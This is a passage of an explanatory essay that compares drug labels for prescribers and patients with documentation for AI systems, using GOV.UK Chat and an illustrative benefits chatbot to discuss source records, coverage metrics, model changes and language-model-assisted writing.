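Drug rates have a milder version of the same problem, because they depend on the trial that produced them. Regulators require the trial's conditions to appear alongside the figures, and AI providers could do the same for test scores. Tests also change. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models scored lower even though they had not got worse. A document would therefore need to give the versions of both the test and the model.

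AI providers can repeat a test far more easily than drug companies can. Repeating the ARISTOTLE trial would mean recruiting another 18,000 patients, while a provider can put the same questions to a new model within days. But ARISTOTLE counted strokes and deaths, whereas most AI tests count wrong answers. That count doesn't show how many people were harmed, because users notice some mistakes and act on others.

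### Most AI documents have no outside reviewer

The FDA can block a drug over its label, but nobody has comparable power over most documentation for AI systems. Even a product that goes through a regulator may lack a standard label. *"Nutrition Facts Labels" for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (Gerke, 2023) reports that the FDA had already cleared or approved more than 520 AI-based devices, and says labelling standards are urgently needed. Companies increasingly sell such devices directly to consumers as apps and wearables, so the reader may have no professional to ask.

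This objection is more serious than the others. American pharmacy printouts, which no authority approved, often lacked essential warnings. An AI label that nobody has reviewed could be worse than no label if it looks official. The Michigan participants assumed that somebody had checked the tool, and Zhu found that patients trusted a device more when its label mentioned regulatory approval. A company that made its AI label look like a drug label might gain some of that trust without having its system checked.

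Lawmakers could create a reviewer for AI labels. Ghassemi suggests that developers and deployers write the label and that US health agencies validate its claims before anyone uses the system. Sendak and colleagues propose a hospital committee, which would need no new law and could refuse to install a tool with a poor label. A large hospital could set up such a committee fairly easily, but small clinics and most supermarket chains probably couldn't.

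### Why US law lets manufacturers warn the doctor

Having separate drug documents for prescribers and patients also relies on the doctor, who reads the professional label, chooses the drug and talks to the patient. US courts built the learned intermediary doctrine on this relationship. The doctrine generally lets a manufacturer warn the doctor instead of the patient. Courts reason that the doctor understands the warning, knows the patient's medical history and decides whether the risk is worth taking.

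Courts can be strict about this. *Acting with AI* (2026) cites a 2012 decision in which the Supreme Court of Texas refused to bypass the doctor, even though the company had also marketed to patients. But some courts have required manufacturers to warn patients directly when the usual reasoning breaks down:

- **Mass vaccination:** In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), people received a polio vaccine at a public clinic, where no doctor weighed the risk for each of them.
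- **Contraceptive pills:** In *MacDonald v. Ortho* (1985), the highest court in Massachusetts reasoned that women take an active part in choosing the pill and may see the doctor only once a year.
- **Advertising to consumers:** In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's highest court held that a company that advertises a drug to patients can't then rely on the doctor to warn them.
- **Compulsory patient warnings:** In *Edwards v. Basel* (1997), which concerned nicotine patches, Oklahoma's highest court made an exception for products whose makers the FDA requires to warn patients directly.

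These exceptions vary from state to state, as the Texas decision shows. The contraceptive case illustrates how much the wording of a patient document can matter. The manufacturer's booklet warned of blood clots in the brain but never used the word "stroke". A woman who had a stroke testified that she hadn't known of the risk, and the court upheld the jury's finding that the warning was inadequate.

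*Acting with AI* considers how the learned intermediary doctrine might apply to AI systems for doctors, lawyers and other professionals. If the system gives these professionals adequate information about its uncertainty, sources and scope, they remain responsible for checking its advice. If it supplies false information without those details, the developer can't use the doctrine as a defence. Incomplete documentation for deployers could therefore leave the developer liable.

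Courts have not settled how product liability applies to AI systems. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) finds no established product-liability doctrine even for legal research tools that invent cases, although the lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its content. Outside legal research, a New York trial court has let product-liability claims about the design of ByteDance's algorithms go ahead.

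A doctor is a reasonable choice to pass on a drug's warnings because doctors have relevant training, a duty of care and contact with the person at risk. If an AI provider wants to leave the warnings to a deployer, the deployer needs some of these too, and deployers vary greatly in how far they have them.

### A hospital alert

AI comes closest to the relationship between a prescriber and a patient in cases like software that warns a hospital doctor that a patient may be developing sepsis. The doctor has medical training, owes the patient a duty of care and can examine the patient. Many doctors know little about how such models work, but with a good page of instructions they don't need to know much.

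Doctors are much less sure of their duties towards the software. *It's still 100% on me* (2026) reports that US physicians wanted to warn colleagues about the shortcomings of an AI tool that recommends drugs, but did not want to become liable for them. One asked whether noticing a missing warning about low blood sugar would create a duty to tell somebody, and concluded, "That's not my job." A doctor who suspects a new side effect of a drug can report it to the regulator. A hospital would need an equally clear way to report software faults, or the provider might never learn that its document was wrong.

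The provider also cannot count on doctors to tell patients about the software. *Data over dialogue* (2025) discusses the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen's view that US clinicians may have only narrow duties to disclose their use of AI. Such a duty might arise, for example, when a system lets a non-specialist do work that normally requires a specialist. However, Digital Diagnostics, which makes AI software for eye screening, advises clinicians to tell patients that the software analyses their images. This advice resembles the patient counselling section of the US drug label.

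Advice of this kind still depends on a busy doctor remembering it. For the most serious drug risks, the law instead requires the pharmacy to hand over a Medication Guide every time it dispenses the drug. A hospital could similarly include the user document with the appointment letter or the test results. Some of the Michigan participants pointed out that patients who never log in to the hospital's online portal would miss anything posted only there.

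### A hiring tool

The supermarket's store manager has much less in common with a doctor. The manager works for the employer, may have had an afternoon's training on the recruitment software, and never meets most of the applicants the software ranks low. Discrimination law limits what the manager may do, but nobody expects managers to put an applicant's interests first. The chain may prefer to keep quiet about the software's weaknesses, because applicants who knew of them would have grounds to complain.

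The vaccine exception is closer to this case than the main rule is. It applied because nobody at the clinic made an individual judgement about each person, and a manager who reads only the top 50 applications makes no judgement about the other 150. The provider must still warn the chain about employment gaps, because only the chain can change how it uses the ranking. But neither the provider nor the law should assume that the warning will reach the applicants.

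It would be better if the provider wrote the core of the applicant's document and the chain had a legal duty to pass it on unchanged, as a pharmacy must with a Medication Guide. The chain would add whom to contact and what part the ranking plays. The document would have to come with the application form, because an applicant who learns about the fault only after a rejection is too late to explain the gap in a covering letter.

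### A chatbot with no intermediary

A parent who asks a chatbot about a rash uses the provider's product directly. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) points out that malpractice law determines who is responsible when a clinician's advice harms a patient, but that no equivalent law covers a chatbot's advice. In the US, Section 230 protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, but it is unclear whether this protection covers a chatbot's answers.

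A court outside the US took a stricter view, treating Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, as Google's own statements. It rejected the argument that Google was not responsible for them because it advised users to check the results. If other courts agree, a disclaimer under the text box such as "can make mistakes" will give companies less legal protection than they may hope.

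Non-prescription medicines are a better model for chatbots than prescription drugs. An American who buys ibuprofen in a supermarket gets a standard panel of facts on the pack, which has to be enough because no doctor is involved. Similarly, a chatbot's user document should explain which uses the company has tested, which it advises against and when to ask a person instead. The company would still need a longer technical document for regulators, researchers and businesses that build on the model, but it could not rely on those readers to warn users.

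### Which systems suit two documents

Separate documents for deployers and users work best when the system has a defined task, does not change between tests, and is used by a trained professional who has a duty to the person affected. Sepsis alerts and software that reads scans meet these conditions. A hospital can judge the deployer document, a clinician can answer questions about the user document, and both describe the same limited set of uses.

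Systems that help decide on jobs, loans or welfare benefits also have defined tasks, so their providers can write and test both documents in much the same way. But the deployer often doesn't owe the affected person the kind of duty a doctor owes a patient, and may never meet them. That person therefore needs a separate document more than a hospital patient does, and the law would have to make sure they receive it.

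General-purpose chatbots fit the model least well because they have no fixed list of uses, can change every few weeks and have no intermediary comparable to a prescriber. The model fits better when a chatbot has a narrow job, such as answering questions only about a bank's own accounts. The bank can list the tasks, test the chatbot on them and have staff ready to take over. Such a chatbot could reasonably have a deployer document for the bank and a short user document for customers.

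## How to write and maintain both documents for one AI system

The British government already publishes two descriptions of GOV.UK Chat, a narrow-purpose chatbot that answers questions from the public using guidance on the government's website and a language model from Anthropic. The technical description, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, follows a national standard for recording the algorithmic tools that public bodies use. The plain-language one is a web page called *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025).

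In June 2026 the technical record was still the version of 7 October 2025, which covers a four-week test with no more than 2,000 users, after which the service would withdraw access. But the chatbot had a soft launch in March 2026, and by mid-May more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026). The user page was updated on 20 March, so in this case the technical document fell behind. Neither document gives an error rate, although the service had claimed 90 percent accuracy in tests, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*.

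Such delays seem to be common. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that major changes to AI models rarely lead to changes in their documentation. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running AI systems, calls the result "code–document drift" and links it to writing documents by hand after development. One way to reduce the drift is to write both documents from a source record, which is a single dated list of statements about the system.

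### A source record for a benefits chatbot

Suppose a city's benefits office, the deployer, puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about housing, child and disability benefits. A software company, the provider, built the chatbot on a general-purpose model that it rents from a model maker. All figures in this example are illustrative.

The source record has ten statements. The provider is responsible for those that begin with P and the office for those that begin with D. M1 is the model version, and the dates are in 2027.

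| ID | Statement | Evidence | Model version | Date | Audience | Must appear in user document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Answers general questions about three benefits; does not decide claims | Product specification | M1 | 11 Jan | Both | Yes |
| P2 | Wrong on 16 of 400 questions about who qualifies (4%) | Test T1 | M1 | 11 Jan | Both | Yes |
| P3 | Wrong on 18 of 200 questions about payment amounts (9%); 14 of the 18 too high | Test T2 | M1 | 11 Jan | Both | Yes |
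| P4 | Wrong on 24 of 200 questions in languages other than English (12%) | Test T3 | M1 | 11 Jan | Both | Yes |
| P5 | Model maker gives 60 days' notice before withdrawing a version | Model maker's website | M1 | 11 Jan | Deployer | No |
| P6 | Test results hold only for the provider's standard instructions | Test plan | M1 | 11 Jan | Deployer | No |
| D1 | Draws on 310 of the office's web pages, copied every night | Connection settings | Any | 18 Jan | Deployer | No |
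| D2 | Cannot see or change anyone's claim | Access settings | Any | 18 Jan | Both | Yes |
| D3 | Nobody checks answers before users see them; staff read 50 conversations a week | Review procedure | Any | 18 Jan | Both | Yes |
| D4 | Users can check an answer by phone or with the online benefits calculator | Service directory | Any | 18 Jan | Both | Yes |

The evidence column serves the same purpose as the annotations in a drug company's draft label. If the provider withdraws test T2, anyone can see that P3 is no longer supported.

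The last column matters most, because without it nobody could tell a harmless omission from a fault. The office might mark a statement "yes" if a user who didn't know it could lose money, miss a deadline or wrongly give up on a claim. The provider shouldn't set these marks alone, because it would prefer not to publicize P3. Advisers who help claimants would be good judges, and a regulator could set a minimum list.

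The identifiers let a writer link individual sentences, which the section codes in American drug labels do not allow. Kraishan (2026), in *PlainPairs*, tried to link the existing US documents after the fact. The corpus has 35,177 prescription labels with a patient text, and a program matched 250,829 passages from the patient texts to the professional sections that their headings pointed to. A blind manual check of 100 pairs supported the matching for seven of ten heading types. That is a good result for documents that were not written to be linked by computer, but a checker that relied on headings could not trust the other three types. The provider and the office have no existing documents to link, so they can attach an identifier to each sentence as they write it and hide the identifiers from the public.

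### The same fact in two wordings

The table gives three of the statements as they might appear in each document.

| ID | Deployer document | User document |
|---|---|---|
| P3 | In test T2 (model M1, standard instructions, 11 January 2027), 18 of 200 answers about payment amounts were wrong (9 percent), and 14 of the 18 were too high. Staff must not quote amounts from the chatbot. | Don't rely on the chatbot to tell you how much money you will get. In tests it got about 9 amounts in 100 wrong, and most of those were too high. Use our benefits calculator instead. |
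| D2 | The chatbot has no connection to the claims system. It cannot read or amend a claim, and a conversation does not count as notice of a change in circumstances. | The chatbot can't see your claim. If you tell it about a new job or address, you have not told the office. You still need to report the change to us. |
| D3 | Users receive answers without prior review. A trained officer reads 50 randomly chosen conversations each week. | Nobody checks an answer before you see it. Our staff read some conversations later, but they may never read yours. |

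The user wording of P3 drops the name of the test and the model version but keeps the rate, because readers would probably take a word such as "occasionally" to mean a very different rate. It also keeps the direction of the error, because someone who expects too much money may sign a lease they can't afford. The sentence about the calculator depends on both D4 and P3, so it carries both identifiers.

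For D2, the user needs to know the consequence more than the technical fact. A claimant who mentions a new job to the chatbot could easily believe the office now knows, and might later have to repay several months of benefit.

Every factual sentence in the user document should have an identifier. If a writer adds that the chatbot is "available around the clock", somebody has to either add that claim to the record with evidence or remove it from the user document.

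### Coverage, contradictions and delay

Piorkowski, González and colleagues (2020), in *Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems*, proposed nine qualities for judging AI documentation, including completeness, clarity and vocabulary that suits the reader. They had 35 people who build AI models try them out. The qualities are useful for judging one document, but none of them compares it with another document about the same product. Three simple measures can do that:

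- **Coverage** is the number of required statements that a document correctly includes, divided by the number it was required to include.
- **Contradictions** is the number of statements in the record with which the document conflicts.
- **Delay** is the number of days from a change in the record to the matching change in the document.

The user document must contain seven of the ten statements. Suppose the first draft leaves out P4, on other languages, and turns D3 into "Our staff check the chatbot's answers." That sentence is wrong because staff read only a sample, and only after users have seen the answers. The draft has five of the seven statements right, so its coverage is 5 ÷ 7, or 71 percent, with one contradiction. A contradicted statement must not count as present, or a document that contradicted every statement could score 100 percent. The deployer document needs all ten statements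 and has them, so its coverage is 100 percent.

The office should fix both faults before it publishes anything. A score below 100 percent means the document lacks a statement that somebody decided users had to know, and a list of the missing statements is more useful than the score. Like Aziz's count for the South African leaflets, the percentage treats all gaps the same, even though some are more dangerous than others.

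Contradictions are harder to count. A program can detect that 9 percent in one document doesn't match 18 percent in another, but conflicts in wording require judgement. The technical record for GOV.UK Chat describes "quick, personalised answers", while the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) describes a tool that "does not attempt to provide advice". Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a personalised answer about somebody's benefits is advice, and the office would do better to reword the sentence than to argue about the count.

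### The model changes

On 1 March the provider moves the chatbot to M2, a newer and cheaper version of the model. It repeats its tests and enters the results in the record on 9 March. The chatbot does about as well as before on most questions, but its errors on payment amounts double from 18 to 36 in 200 questions, a rise too large to attribute to chance. In response, the office has staff read twice as many conversations.

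| ID | Change in the record | Change in the deployer document | Change in the user document | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 15 of 400 wrong, still 4% | Count, version and date | None | Provider |
| P3 | 36 of 200 wrong, now 18%; 30 of the 36 too high | Counts, rate, version and date | "9 amounts in 100" becomes "18 amounts in 100" | Provider supplies both texts, office publishes the user text |
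| P4 | 24 of 200 wrong, as before | Version and date | None | Provider |
| P1, P5, P6 | Confirmed for M2 | Version and date | None | Provider |
| D3 | Staff read 100 conversations a week | Number of conversations | None | Office |
| D1, D2, D4 | None | None | None | Nobody |

Seven statements change in the deployer document. Only one changes in the user document, apart from the date at the top, but it is the one most likely to cost somebody money.

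The provider publishes the new deployer document on 11 March, a delay of two days. The office sends the user text to its web team and translators and publishes it on 30 March, a delay of 21 days. On 20 March, the user document's coverage would have been 6 ÷ 7, or 86 percent, with one contradiction, although its text had not changed since it scored 100 percent.

Measuring delay only from the record makes the provider look better than it should. The chatbot had been running on M2 for eight days when the provider updated the record, so users had the old error rate for 29 days in all. The provider and the office should also log the date the system changed. The office could post a temporary warning on the first day: "We have just updated the chatbot. Don't use it to work out amounts until we have tested it."

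It would be even better to test M2 while the public is still using M1, and to release the new model and both new documents on the same day. The provider can do this only if the model maker gives it enough notice. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, compared the policies of five model makers and Together AI, which hosts other developers' models. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice, which would cover the 29 days that the office and provider needed. Together AI promises two to three weeks, which would not, and Google promises none for its stable models. These promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit, and no contract guaranteed a stable model. In the two cases where Facchini could compare a promise with what happened, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months' notice instead of the six they had promised.

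A provider may not notice the change. Since 8 October 2026, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the redirect in its changelog, but the model's responses do not show it.

Keeping the same version of a model helps, but its behaviour can still change. Facchini had models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. When GPT-4.1 was tested again a year later under the same version name, its pattern of preferences was significantly different. At first it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more than others on average, and a year later the gap was €12,966. Facchini could not establish why. A provider should therefore repeat a small part of its tests every month, even if nobody has announced a change.

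The provider should also vary its tests. The older DeepSeek model in Facchini's experiment mostly favoured founders from elite universities by giving them more money. Its successor gave them much less extra money but was far more likely to fund them at all. Anyone who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that the bias had nearly gone. Similarly, M2 might have started to give wrong payment dates, an error that none of the provider's three tests would detect.

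### What the provider knows and what only the office knows

An error rate of 18 percent is a fault in the product that a more accurate warning doesn't fix. The office decides to instruct the chatbot to refuse questions about amounts and link to the calculator instead. This is sensible, but it changes the system. Questions about who qualifies often mention income, so the chatbot might now refuse many of those too. According to P6, the provider's results hold only for its standard instructions, so P2, P3 and P4 no longer describe the office's chatbot.

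The office should record the new instruction as D5, mark the three test results as out of date, and either repeat the tests or pay the provider to do it. Until the results arrive, the office can keep the old rates in the user document if it labels them as measured before the change. It would also add a line telling users that the chatbot will not give amounts.

In general, the provider can state what it designed the system to do, how it tested the system, which faults it knows about and which model the system uses. Only the office knows what instructions it has added, what data it has connected and what its staff review. If one of the office's 310 web pages lists last year's income limit, the chatbot will repeat the mistake, and the provider's tests will not reveal it.

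Larger changes can also shift legal responsibility. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The office would take on those duties if it connected the chatbot to the claims system and let the chatbot assess who qualifies.

### Who should write the user document

If the provider alone wrote the user document, it could supply only P1 to P4, 4 of the 7 required statements. It could update the text for all its customers in an afternoon, but users would not learn that nobody checks the chatbot's answers first, or that telling the chatbot about a new job doesn't count as reporting it.

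The office alone could supply D2, D3 and D4, or 43 percent, from its own knowledge and would have to take the rest from the deployer document. Rewriting information for a new document tends to lose some of it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, found that when developers adapt a model, the new model's card is on average about half as long as the original's, though some of the missing text may be available through a link. Copied text can also come from the wrong source. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) describes teams that were short of time and reused text from a different system's documentation.

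Joint authorship can cover all seven statements. The provider would write both wordings of its own statements, since it understands the tests, and the office would add its lines and publish the result. The office could make the provider's warnings stronger or easier to read but not weaker. The main drawback is that each side can be left waiting for the other, as happened during the 21 days in March. A contract could prevent most of these delays by giving the office two working days to object to a new line from the provider, after which the line goes online automatically.

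*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in a similar way inside a company, with separate AI Act templates for data, models and applications. The team responsible for each part writes its own document and refers to the others instead of repeating them. Each version stays unchanged once it is finished. Finished versions of the source record should also stay unchanged, so that a claimant who appeals in 2028 can find out what the user document contained on the day they used the chatbot.

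Joint authorship is the best of the three arrangements for this chatbot. An organisation that both builds and runs a system, as the Government Digital Service does, can write nearly everything itself. Even so, the model architecture section of the Service's record contains only a link to Anthropic's launch announcement.

### One layered document or two

The office could instead publish a single document with a short layer for the public on top and the technical details underneath. The UK standard that GOV.UK Chat follows has this structure. *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021), a post on the official Data in government blog, explains that tier 1 is for people without expert knowledge and tier 2 is for specialists such as academics, journalists and campaign groups. If the invented office were British, it might well have to fill in the standard's template, because *Guidance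 for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* lists a chatbot on a local authority's website among the tools that could be in scope.

Winecoff and Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, give the best arguments for a single document. They reviewed 37 proposed formats for AI documentation and 22 studies of how people use them. When an organisation uses several formats, readers can be unsure which ones exist and which is authoritative, even if a central page links to them all. A single document is also easier to produce and maintain. If staff have little time, one good, regularly updated document may be better than several rushed ones.

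GOV.UK Chat has a technical record, a user page and *GOV.UK Chat terms and conditions* (2025). The terms make users responsible for checking the accuracy of the answers, while the user page only advises them to double-check. A person who relied on a wrong answer would have to work out which of these texts applies.

But the same service shows the weakness of layers. The public tier of its technical record contains the chatbot's name, a one-sentence description, a web link and an email address. It has no warnings, so the service still needed a separate user page.

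Winecoff and Bogen also found good reasons to write separately for each group of readers. A document meant for everyone may not meet any group's needs, and people without technical training struggle even with simplified technical details. In one study, a significant proportion of non-technical staff who used documentation to assess a model's risks could not correctly identify what the model was for. A document for a particular reader can also explain what that person should do. The office's IT manager can change the chatbot's instructions, whereas a claimant can only phone or use the calculator.

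A layered document saves less work than it appears to. P3 still needs one wording for specialists and another for claimants, whether they are in one file or two. The office mainly avoids a second round of publishing and the risk of updating one file but forgetting the other. A source record with identifiers already removes much of that risk. Winecoff and Bogen mention expandable sections as a compromise. These could work for the office's own staff, who use the chatbot every day and may sometimes want the details.

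Two documents are better for claimants, as long as it's clear which one has authority. Each should give the date of the record it came from and link to the other. If they differ on a fact, the office should correct them from the record. But a claimant who followed the user document in good faith shouldn't lose money because the deployer document was right.

### Language models as writers

Writing each statement twice is tedious, so providers will want a language model to do it. The published evidence on this comes mostly from medicine and GPT-4, which was released in March 2023.

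Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, had GPT-4 simplify 20 guides that British nurses use to prepare and give injections. Three intensive care pharmacists then compared 153 subsections with the originals. At least one of them found an omission in 30 subsections (20 percent), a change of meaning in 18 (12 percent) and an addition in 7 (5 percent). GPT-4 changed "hypotension" (low blood pressure) to "hypertension" (high blood pressure) in one case, and "mg/mL" to "mg" in another. It made the text slightly easier to read, but no more so than human authors did when they revised it.

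In another study, *What's Going On With Me*, GPT-4 turned hospital discharge letters into letters for patients. It fully carried over 56 of 72 points that mattered for safety (78 percent), partly carried over 5 and omitted 11. The review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* reports that ChatGPT summaries of drug labels were readable but needed careful checking for missing safety information.

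These rates probably overstate the problem today. Nelson and Wright (2026), in *Beyond GPT-4*, point out that the injection study used a single model to edit the text and guard against mistakes. In a newer arrangement, one model rewrites the text, another checks for omissions, and ordinary software checks names, units and numbers. Nelson and Wright expect this to preserve more content but still consider expert review and user testing essential. Their argument is reasonable, though they give no error rates for the newer arrangement.

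The source record also makes the task easier. The nurses' guides were long texts, and GPT-4 had to select the important points from them. For the chatbot, people have already selected those points, so the model only has to reword one statement at a time, and a missing statement is easy to spot.

### Software that checks the result

LabelComp, an FDA tool, compares an old and a new professional label and highlights side effects that appear only in the new one (Neyarapally, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Description and Validation of a Novel AI Tool, LabelComp*). On 87 pairs of labels, it found 305 new side effects and missed one, which was in a footnote to a table. It also raised many false or partly wrong alarms, so only 66 percent of the items it highlighted were correctly identified new side effects, or 88 percent on the most lenient count. That balance suits this purpose, because a reviewer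 can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, but a missed side effect may go unnoticed for years.

LabelComp compares a document with its earlier version, so it can't show whether the patient leaflet has to change as well. In the benefits example, ordinary software can do this check without AI. When the provider edits P3, the software can find every sentence with that identifier, send it to whoever is responsible and track how many days have passed.

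A language model would be more useful for checking meaning. The provider could give it one required statement and the sentence with the same identifier, and ask whether a reader would learn the same fact from both, rather than asking whether two long documents agree. The user document would need seven of these short questions. A different model from the one that wrote the text should answer them, although two models can still make the same mistake.

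A general similarity score is not a good substitute, because a single wrong letter or a missing "not" hardly affects the score of a long text. In the injection study, Jones and colleagues scored how close each rewritten guide was in meaning to the original, from 0 to 1. The guide for amiodarone, a heart drug, scored 0.95, among the highest of the 20, yet it was one of the four guides where the pharmacists' findings were concentrated.

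### Reviewers and test readers

Human reviewers miss things too. Of the 55 problems that three pharmacists found in the rewritten guides, 36 (65 percent) were each noticed by only one of them. On average, each pharmacist flagged about half of the 55. Some of the problems were probably matters of opinion, such as whether a reworded warning had become weaker. But one reviewer is not enough for P3. The office and the provider should each have a reviewer check it without seeing the other's comments.

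People also have to decide whether the record itself is right, since test T2 may have contained only easy questions. The weekly reading of conversations helps them check this by showing how the chatbot performs on the questions people really ask. Random samples will miss most rare faults, so the office could add software like the Government Digital Service's, which monitors live conversations and flags possible problems for human review (*Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026).

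None of this shows whether claimants understand the user document, so the office still needs to test it with people like them. In the injection study, two guides had been through both user testing and revision by GPT-4, and GPT-4 improved their readability less than user testing had. Jones and colleagues also cite an earlier trial in which user-tested guides led to 2.5 times as many injections without errors. Those readers were health professionals carrying out a task, so the effect on claimants could well be smaller.

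Testing can also uncover beliefs that no reviewer would think of. When the Government Digital Service tested early versions of its chatbot, some people believed that the answers couldn't be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, and others were sure they would spot any mistake. The designers responded by telling users, before their first question, that the tool can present false information confidently (*How we're designing GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). Visitors to a benefits office's website may trust its chatbot in the same way. A good test question would be: "You told the chatbot that you have started a job. Does the office know?"

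The office doesn't have to repeat the interviews after every change. Replacing 9 with 18 in a sentence people already understand needs only a careful check. The new line about refusing to give amounts does need testing, because a claimant might take the refusal to mean the amount is zero.
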